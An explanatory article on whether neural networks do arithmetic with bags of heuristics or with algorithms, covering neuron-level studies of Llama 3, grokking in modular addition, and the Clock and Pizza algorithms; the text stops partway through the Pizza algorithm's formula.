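# Do neural networks solve algorithmic tasks with heuristics or with algorithms?

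## What is the difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers can therefore train a network to add correctly without knowing how it adds. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the network's internal activity.

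Much of this research uses tasks with exact rules, such as arithmetic, because they have definite right answers and known procedures for finding them. An *algorithm* is one procedure, with defined intermediate steps, that works for every input of the task. *Memorisation* is storing individual input and output pairs. A *heuristic* is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours the answers that fit it. A *bag of heuristics* is a mechanism in which many heuristics add up, in no fixed order, to produce the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that four language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, which they distinguished from both algorithms and memorisation. The design of the models partly determines how sharp this contrast can be.

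### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass all positions of the input through the same stack of layers. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The model first splits a prompt such as "226 + 68 =" into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number up to about a thousand, so this prompt has four tokens.

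Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally defines this vector as the sum of one that encodes the token and one that encodes its position. This sum is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory.

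*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head scores how relevant each position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. In the addition prompt, heads have to bring information about 226 and 68 to the "=" sign, because the model produces its answer there.

The feed-forward or *MLP* layers work on each position separately. In its simplest form, such a layer adds to the stream

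$$\sum_n a_n v_n, \qquad a_n = \max(0,\; k_n \cdot x + b_n),$$

where $x$ is the current state of the stream and each $n$ is one *neuron*. The vector $k_n$ fixes the input pattern to which the neuron responds, the constant $b_n$ shifts its threshold, and $v_n$ is the output that the neuron writes in proportion to its activity $a_n$. A neuron might respond when both operands are odd, for instance, and write a vector that favours even answers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary, a score that it then turns into a probability. Since all contributions to the stream add up, a hundred weak pushes towards "294" can do the work of one strong push.

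### Tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and position to pick the answer to a sum from 1,000 candidates, and found where in the model the answer becomes readable. Sawant and Krejčí caution that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

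Interventions give stronger evidence of what causes a model's output. In an *ablation*, the researcher switches a component off, or replaces its activity with an average over many inputs, and observes what the model does worse. *Activation patching* is more specific, since it replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "21 + 17 =", stored its activity, and then ran it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's activity replaced by the stored version. If the probability of 38 rises and that of 158 falls, the component carries something that affects the answer.

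Repeated over many components, such tests pick out a *circuit*, the subset of components that carries out a given task. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the model's performance the circuit keeps when researchers neutralise everything else. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, $M$ is the full model, $c$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged out. If $NL$ is 1 for $M$, 0.9 for $c$ and 0.2 for $\varnothing$, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. A high value means the researchers have found where the computation happens, but not what kind of computation it is, since the circuit could implement either a lookup table or an adder.

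### Three ways to add two numbers

Suppose a machine has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. It could store the answers in a table of a million entries, or about half as many if it ignores the order of the operands. Looking up an answer takes one step, but the entry for 226 + 68 doesn't help with 226 + 69, so the machine can answer only the sums that training supplied.

Column addition needs far less storage. Two digits and an incoming carry can combine in 200 ways, and the same 200 facts serve every column. To add 226 + 68, the machine adds the units to get 14, writes 4 and carries 1. The tens then give 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 and the hundreds give 2, so the answer is 294. The machine has to work through the columns in order, because each column needs the carry from the one before it. In 999 + 1, the carry passes through every column. A machine that works this way fails when a sum has more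 columns than the machine has steps.

A bag of heuristics for the same sum might contain one rule that responds to last digits of 6 and 8 and favours every answer ending in 4, along with several rules that respond to the rough size of the total. Give each rule one vote:

| Candidate | Ends in 4 | 270–299 | 280–309 | 290–319 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 294 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
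| 295 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 304 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No single rule contains the answer, but together the rules give 294 the highest score. If the last range rule does not fire, 284 ties with 294, and the machine may answer 284, which is ten too low. Such a bag needs fewer parts than the table and can answer sums that were not in its training data. It fails where its rules are too few, too weak or slightly misplaced.

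### Why correct answers do not settle the matter

A bag of heuristics can give the right answer for every input in a finite set. For example, take ten rules for the last digit of the sum and 200 rules for its range, one each for 0–9, 10–19 and so on up to 1990–1999. For any of the million pairs, one rule of each sort applies, and only the correct sum fits both. A full table and column addition are also always right, so a perfect score over the whole range doesn't show which of the three a network uses. Success on pairs that the researchers kept out of training is evidence against a pure table, but both of the other mechanisms can pass that test.

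Asking whether single parts of a network seem algorithmic doesn't help much either. Column addition, for example, can be done in parallel. A carry enters the hundreds column if the tens digits sum to 10 or more, or if they sum to exactly 9 while the units digits sum to 10 or more. For longer numbers, a carry enters a column whenever some column to its right produces one and every column in between sums to 9. A machine can check all these conditions at once. A reader commenting under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on a network that predicts legal moves in a board game, used an adder of this sort to argue that fast parallel computation always tends to look like a collection of local checks. The commenter pointed out that an ordinary program with loops also runs as a long series of small checks, and that these no longer have an order when they run in parallel.

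The architecture of transformers largely forces them to compute in this way. Complexity theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates and are unrelated to the circuits of interpretability research. The depth of a Boolean circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates the basic result that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute a transformer's forward pass if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof, which builds a small Boolean circuit for each operation in a layer and joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is too.

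The gates required are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Theorists call the resulting class TC⁰, and the smaller class without majority gates AC⁰. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that the parallel adder fits into AC⁰, whereas multiplication needs majority gates. Because a majority gate counts votes, finding that a network adds up votes is weak evidence that it lacks an algorithm.

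### One description for every size

Complexity theory faced a similar problem long before transformers. A Boolean circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a task with inputs of every length needs a *family* of circuits, one for each length. If the circuits in a family don't have to be related to each other, a family of tiny circuits can "solve" even problems that no computer program can solve. Strobl and colleagues give the example of languages whose strings consist only of 1s. There is one string of each length, so the circuit for length $n$ only has to output a fixed yes or no, and the right answer is built in when the circuit is chosen.

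The remedy is to require the family of circuits to be *uniform*, meaning that a single machine with strictly limited resources can take the input length $n$ and produce a description of the $n$th circuit. This suggests that a family of circuits counts as one parallel algorithm when one short description generates the circuit for every input size. The parallel adder meets this criterion because the sentence about columns that sum to 9 covers numbers of any length.

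Perhaps surprisingly, the 210 rules also have a short description. "One rule for each last digit and one for each block of ten" generates all of them, as well as the rules for four-digit numbers. But the number of blocks grows tenfold with each extra digit, to 2,000 and then 20,000, which breaks the polynomial limit on size. The range rules also have to distinguish 289 from 290, so each one already accounts for the carry. A bag with irregular ranges and unexplained gaps may have no description shorter than a list of its rules.

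The criterion needs adjusting before it is useful for trained networks. Strobl and colleagues observe that if input length has a fixed maximum, every language becomes finite and many of the theoretical distinctions disappear. If the length is unlimited, a transformer meets the criterion too easily, because its weights are already a finite description that covers every length. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, grants that the full list of a network's matrices could be called an algorithm, but not an informative one. Seiller therefore asks whether a program has a *succinct* algorithm, meaning a description whose size is at most $f(n)$ for a program of size $n$, where $f(n)/n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

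There are far fewer short descriptions than long programs, so the share of programs of size $n$ that have a succinct algorithm tends to zero as $n$ grows. This result applies to programs picked at random. Training does not pick weights at random, so the result cannot be used to estimate how likely a trained network is to have a succinct algorithm. Still, a compact procedure inside a large network calls for an explanation and should not be the default assumption. Failing to find one proves little, because no general method can show that no shorter description exists.

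### A matter of degree

Seiller leaves the choice of $f$ open, and for a single network of a given size the definition sets no threshold for how short a description must be. An algorithm can also contain memorised facts or heuristics. Column addition uses 200 memorised facts, and a network could compute its digit sums by heuristics and still combine them by a general carry rule. It makes more sense to ask how close a mechanism is to a single procedure, and researchers can measure several things that help answer this.

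The first is how widely the parts are shared. Deleting one entry from the million-entry table makes one sum go wrong. Deleting the rule for 290–299 from the bag of 210 leaves 2,955 sums without an answer, and deleting a last-digit rule leaves 100,000 without one. Disabling the carry in column addition breaks all 833,625 of the million sums that involve a carry. Ablation measures this sharing directly, although a network with two copies of the same part may show no damage when it loses one.

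An algorithm also has intermediate variables, which researchers can test for by patching, or copying activity from one run of the network into another. The sums 226 + 68 = 294 and 221 + 63 = 284 have the same tens and hundreds digits in their operands and the same last digit in their answers, but only the first has a carry out of the units column. If copying the activity of one small component from the second run into the first changes the answer from 294 to 284, and similar swaps work across many other sums, that component is acting as the carry. A bag of heuristics need not have such a component. Researchers can automate the search for these variables, for example with distributed alignment search, but a search that is too flexible can find an algorithm the network doesn't use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by which sufficiently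 complex mappings can match a network to any suitable algorithm, including ones that it does not seem to implement in any real sense. Researchers could also miss an algorithm that the network does use, if its variables don't match the categories they look for. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types that people can recognise, and they acknowledge that these types may differ from the abstractions the model has learned.

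Heuristics and algorithms can also differ in how they handle new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* draws a comparison with a child who has apparently learned a general procedure for judging whether things stand in the same relation. If the child fails the same task with new shapes and arrows, the first test did not measure the intended competence. For addition, the obvious new inputs are larger numbers, because a lookup table has no entries for them but column addition still works. Failures are harder to interpret in language models. Llama 3 8B has single tokens only for numbers up to about a thousand, so larger numbers are split into several tokens, and a failure on them could come from the unfamiliar format or from the lack of a general procedure.

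## How do language models add and subtract small numbers?

Nikankin and colleagues reached their conclusion about bags of heuristics by narrowing their search from whole layers to single neurons. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training on arithmetic and no worked examples in the prompts, to see what ordinary training on text produces. Each prompt had four tokens (an operand, an operator, a second operand and "="), and the answer had to be a single token.

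The models differ widely in accuracy. With operands up to 300, Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, while Pythia-6.9B gets 30% and 4%. For each operator, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their findings on Pythia's subtraction therefore apply only to the few problems it gets right. Their most detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, but they found similar results in the other models.

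### From layers to neurons

The search began with activation patching, applied to one attention head or MLP layer at a time. The researchers scored each component by a measure that amounts to

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p}{q} + \frac{q'}{p'}\right) - 1.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the right answer before and after patching, and $p'$ and $q'$ are the same probabilities for the answer to the prompt that supplied the copied activity. If patching lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of the other answer from 0.01 to 0.03, both ratios equal 3 and $E$ is 2. A high score means the answer depends heavily on the patched component.

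MLP layers scored higher than attention heads overall. The first MLP layer mattered at the operands and the operator, where it adds information about each number separately. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers near 17 or 170. The middle and late MLP layers mattered at the "=" sign.

Just six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, although multiplication needs twenty. Three heads serve all four operators by copying information to the "=" sign. A head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 16 copies the first. When the researchers blocked earlier heads from moving information into the operator and operand positions, the circuit worked as well as before. Each of the three heads therefore carries information about a single token, and the model has to combine the operands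 after they arrive at the "=" sign.

The whole circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. After that layer, the addition circuit contains no attention heads, so the MLP layers must be writing the answer.

The researchers then patched the neurons in these layers one by one. Most had little effect. For each operator, keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replacing the rest with their averages was enough for high faithfulness. This left 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. On average, two operators share only 54% of the neurons that appear in either set, so the researchers analysed a separate circuit for each of the four operators.

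### What a single neuron contributes

Nikankin and colleagues interpreted these neurons using an idea from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats each neuron as a small memory. The neuron's input vector is a *key* that matches some pattern, and its output vector is a *value* that promotes the tokens likely to follow that pattern. A neuron might respond to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and promote "while" as the next word.

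Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer language model. They sampled 160 neurons and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns in the 25 passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. The link between keys and values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, the token a neuron promoted most matched the next word of its strongest example in at most 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

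A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of the examples, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token for any single neuron in it. The neurons in a layer can therefore combine to produce an answer that none of them promotes most on its own, as a bag of heuristics requires.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity over a grid of operand pairs and used the logit lens to convert its output vector into scores for number tokens. Many plots showed clear stripes, bands or blocks. Some neurons, which the researchers call *direct heuristics*, had activity that depended on both operands and output vectors that favoured the matching results. Others, called *indirect heuristics*, responded to only one operand, and their output vectors often favoured no sensible set of answers. These neurons seem to supply information that later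 layers use.

From the plots, the researchers drew up five types of rule. The examples are neurons in Llama 3 8B.

| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | An addition neuron that favours 254, 255, 253 and nearby numbers |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | A multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, which favours 585, 936 and 546 |
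| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | An addition neuron for results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | A subtraction neuron that favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a set of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | A division neuron for 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Rules about the last digit count as digit patterns, even though the last digit is also the remainder after division by 10. A neuron can also fit several rules. For example, the neuron that favours numbers near 254 fits two overlapping ranges and the pattern "tens digit 5".

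### Working through 226 − 68

Suppose three rules apply to the prompt "226 − 68 =". The first favours results from 150 to 180, which gives 31 candidates. The second favours results that end in 8, which narrows them to 158, 168 and 178. The third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules, because 168 leaves no remainder and 178 leaves 1.

This illustration is simplified, because real neurons add small amounts to logits instead of eliminating candidates. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. Suppose the range and last-digit rules each add 0.5 to every number they cover, and the remainder rule adds 0.3. Then 158 gets 1.3, while 168 and 178 get 1.0. A lead of 0.3 makes 158 only about 1.35 times as likely as 168. If ten rules each gave 158 the same advantage, its lead would be 3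 and it would be about 20 times as likely, so a model that works this way needs many overlapping rules.

Nikankin and colleagues show three neurons that respond to this prompt. One, in layer 24, favours results between 150 and 180, and another favours results that end in 8. The third implements an indirect heuristic, responding when the second operand is 5 to 25 more than a multiple of 50, as 68 is (50 + 18).

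The two direct rules already contain part of the subtraction, since a neuron cannot respond to results between 150 and 180 without some estimate of the difference. A neuron can easily get a rough estimate because its input is a weighted sum. A positive weight on the size of the first operand and a negative weight on the size of the second make its activity depend on the difference. The last digit is harder to get because it repeats every ten numbers. The model could get it from features that repeat in the same way, which other researchers have found in language models. The knockout experiments described below do not settle whether these features make the neurons parts of a single addition procedure.

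### Sorting 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues automated the sorting of neurons because a few hand-picked plots would be weak evidence. If a rule covers $k$ prompts, they took the $k$ prompts on which a neuron was most active and calculated what share of them the rule covers. For direct heuristics, they first multiplied the neuron's activity by the score that its output vector gives the correct answer, so that the neuron also had to promote the correct token. They labelled a neuron with the rule if the share was at least 0.6.

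The rule "the result ends in 8", for example, covers about 9,000 of the some 90,000 additions with operands up to 300. A neuron gets this label if at least 5,400 of the 9,000 prompts that activate it most strongly have answers ending in 8. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator fit at least one rule.

The 91% is less impressive for broad rules than for narrow ones. A neuron with random activity would on average score the share of all prompts that the rule covers. For a last-digit rule this is 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.6. For "the first operand is even" it is 0.5, so a slight preference for even first operands could be enough to pass. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many wrong and missed labels different values would produce, because there is no list of correct labels to check against.

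Labels can also be broadly right but imprecise. The researchers tried only certain intervals, so a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 would get the label "100 to 200". One subtraction neuron is labelled "multiples of 8", but the ten numbers it favours most, including 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16.

The number of neurons that fit a rule depends on which rules researchers test. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to 320 important addition neurons in Llama 3 8B, but used only rules about single digits of the result. Only 66 neurons, about 20%, fitted one. Yet a simple classifier could use the activity of all 320 neurons to predict each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. Neurons can therefore carry information about a digit without responding most strongly to the prompts that a rule predicts.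 The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues could not label may also follow rules that people have not yet recognised.

### Removing the rules

A neuron's label describes when it is active, but not whether the model needs it. In a first knockout experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons labeled with one rule at a time and tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't.

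Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. With the neurons removed, accuracy on addition averaged 56% on covered prompts and 86% on the others. The gap was much smaller for multiplication, at 80% and 89%. Removing the neurons therefore lowers accuracy most on the prompts their labels predict, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat on other prompts, likely in part because many neurons serve more than one rule.

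The model still answered most of the covered prompts for two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt that their rule covers, so the model was already answering those prompts without them. Several kinds of rule also support each answer, and the remaining ones can often make up for the loss. A bag of heuristics should degrade gradually like this, but a procedure with spare copies of its parts might too.

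In the second experiment, the researchers used each prompt's operands and correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply to the prompt. Switching off the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more than the control did in both Llama models, and Pythia and GPT-J showed the same pattern. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at early stages of training.

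This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provides, because the control neurons were also important for arithmetic. The researchers could predict from the rules which neurons the model would need for a particular sum.

Du and colleagues went further and tried to produce specific wrong answers. They first confirmed that their 320 neurons mattered for addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while switching off 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. They then ranked the neurons by how much each helped distinguish one result digit from another. To turn answers ending in 6 into answers ending in 7, they switched off the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activity on sums ending in 7. The model then answered "120 + 16 =" with 137.

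Across all pairs of last digits, the intervention worked in 81.4% of cases. It worked in 68.1% of cases for the tens digit, but only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons on each side. Success also depended on the digits involved. Changing a final 0 to 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. For subtraction, Du and colleagues reached about 61% on the last digit with 150 neurons. They suspect that subtraction relies on other kinds of rules.

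These interventions show that the neurons affect particular features of the answer, but not that the neurons work independently. Column addition would also need components that matter only for certain digits, and switching those off would reduce accuracy only on certain sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that some of these heuristic neurons are fragments of digit-by-digit circuits.

### Why some answers are wrong

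A bag of heuristics could fail on a sum either because too few rules apply or because enough rules apply but give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

On average, more heuristic neurons matched the failed prompts than the successful ones, so a shortage of rules does not explain the wrong answers. The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer, taking into account how active each neuron was and how strongly its output favoured that token. This total was slightly higher for the successful prompts. They concluded that the model fails mainly because the neurons do not raise the correct answer's logit enough. For example, a neuron may stay inactive on a prompt that its rule covers, or activate but add little to that logit.

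The evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference and the sample were both small, and the comparison left out the support for competing answers. A model answers 168 instead of 158 when 168 has the higher logit, which can happen even if 158 has as much support as usual. The results do count against the simplest alternative, that the model fails because it lacks rules for certain sums.

Du and colleagues provide some further support. The model made 388 last-digit errors on their addition prompts, and they corrected 213 of these by adjusting the activity of the top 50 neurons for the relevant digits. In those cases, the model already had neurons that could produce the right digit, but their activity was at the wrong level. The method is not a general fix, because the experimenter has to know the correct digit in advance.

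### Symbols, word problems and code

All these experiments used bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =". A model might use different rules when the same calculation appears in a story or a line of code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and arranged every prompt so that the answer was a single token at the end.

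The format of a problem can greatly affect accuracy. Out of 2,520 multiplication problems, the 1B model solved 21% when they were written in symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% in Python. The 8B model solved 75%, 65% and 97%.

Despite these differences, the models seem to produce the answers at about the same layer in all three formats. In the 8B model, probes first predict the answer with more than 50% accuracy at layer 19 in each format. Naganna and colleagues then ranked the neurons by importance for each format and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included more.

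Addition and subtraction also depend heavily on the shared neurons. When the researchers kept roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per late layer and replaced all other neurons in those layers with their averages, faithfulness on both tasks came close to that of the full model. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact, so these tests cover only the last part of the computation.

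The researchers next looked for calculations that a model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in symbolic addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, it repaired about 90% when the successful run used a word problem, but the results were less consistent when that run used code. Copying random neurons repaired almost nothing.

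Naganna and colleagues take this to mean that failures in one format come mostly from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a separate circuit for that format. The transfers show that the shared neurons encode answers in a similar way across formats. They are weaker evidence about where an error begins, because these neurons write the answer, and copying their activity from a successful run also copies much of that answer. The error could begin earlier, for instance in an attention head that fetched the wrong information from a word problem.

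To test whether shared neurons follow the same rule in each format, Naganna and colleagues applied the 0.6 overlap test again and grouped the labels into families, such as ranges of the result or remainders of an operand. In the 8B model, 53.9% of the labelled addition neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The exact-match rate for the other operators was between 20% and 25%. Exact agreement is a strict standard, because one neuron can belong to several families. On average, 75% of the families that a neuron had in either of two formats appeared in both. Most shared neurons therefore keep some, but not all, of their role when the format changes.

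All the models in these studies received each number as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that this may have shaped their result, because the procedures people learn at school depend on splitting numbers into digits. A model that receives 226 as 2, 2 and 6 might learn to calculate differently.

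## Can a small network learn one exact procedure?

Small transformers that receive each number as a single token can still learn a general procedure for *modular addition*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers train these networks only on this task, which makes it possible to study the whole mechanism.

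### Late success on unseen sums

Power, Burda and colleagues drew attention to such tasks with *Grokking* (2022). They made tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97, trained a two-layer transformer on part of a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about sizes or digits. When trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. It got almost none of the other half right until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to master it.

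This late, fairly sudden move from fitting the training examples to solving unseen ones is called *grokking*. The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the training data could lengthen the median delay by 40% to 50%. For some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network only memorised its examples, even when it had 95% of the table.

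### Adding angles on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, and it began to solve the others after about 10,000 passes over the training data.

The network places numbers on circles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network does the same with sines and cosines. For a modulus $P$, it represents the number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles, $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, according to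 the identities

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v.$$

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a logit of about

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. This procedure is now known as the *Clock algorithm*.

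A single circle scores the right answer only slightly above its neighbours. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87. A second circle with $k = 5$ puts neighbouring hours 150 degrees apart, so it adds 1 to the right answer's score and subtracts 0.87 from each neighbour's. The right answer now scores 2, and the next-highest answers, 0 and 4, each score 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. Like a bag of heuristics, it adds up scores from several parts, but each circle contributes to every addition problem, and the same formula describes all five.

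This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing everything except these frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. The Clock could therefore do the task without the rest of the network's output, which slightly interfered with it.

### The procedure forms before accuracy jumps

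Once they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them earlier in training, using two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the Clock works alone. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the logits, so it measures how much the network can still do from memory.

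During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, which means the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes, training and test performance barely changed, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose as the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the Clock. Test loss fell sharply only after about 9,400 passes, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared. The jump in accuracy therefore came well after the network had built the procedure. These measures cannot predict when a new network will grok, because they depend on knowing which frequencies it will use.

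### Why training gives up memorised answers

Both mechanisms answer the training examples correctly, so something other than accuracy must favour the Clock. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

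where $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures error on the training examples, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights (their norm), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even after every answer is right, larger logits reduce the first term by making the answers more confident. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which increase the second term. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one. Grokking follows if the general circuit is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn.

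The efficiency of memorisation depends on the amount of data, because each extra pair takes larger weights to memorise, while the Clock already covers it. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size, below which memorisation is more efficient. They first trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, whereas networks that used the general circuit did not.

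They then took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, a reversal they call *ungrokking*. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory, because few other explanations of grokking predict that a network would lose a perfect procedure while training on correct examples. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 new networks ended up solving only some of the unseen sums.

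Researchers still disagree about how much weight decay matters. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions), but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Without weight decay, grokking sometimes starts and then stops, because rounding errors keep many examples from influencing the weights.

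Results also differ on how the weight norm changes during grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking while the norm rose throughout training, but in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), all 14 runs with a real delay had a lower norm when they generalised than when they had memorised. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) suggests that the norm may control when a network generalises, while the formation of circuits determines what it learns. Weight decay can also help while the norm is still rising. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two-layer networks, where weight decay removed surplus frequencies from each neuron as test loss fell.

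Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent, the usual training method, has a similar preference. They also assume that no circuits lie between memorisation and the general solution. A bag of heuristics would be an intermediate circuit, since it works on many unseen inputs but not necessarily all.

### The Pizza algorithm

Networks can solve even this one task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much attention could depend on the input. With ordinary attention, they found signs of the Clock algorithm. When they fixed attention to weight both numbers equally, they found another procedure, which they called the *Pizza algorithm*.

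This procedure starts from the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint is at 30 degrees, on the same line but across the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of thin pizza slices around it. This requires absolute values, which MLP layers can compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply features of the two inputs.

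For one circle, the logits are approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

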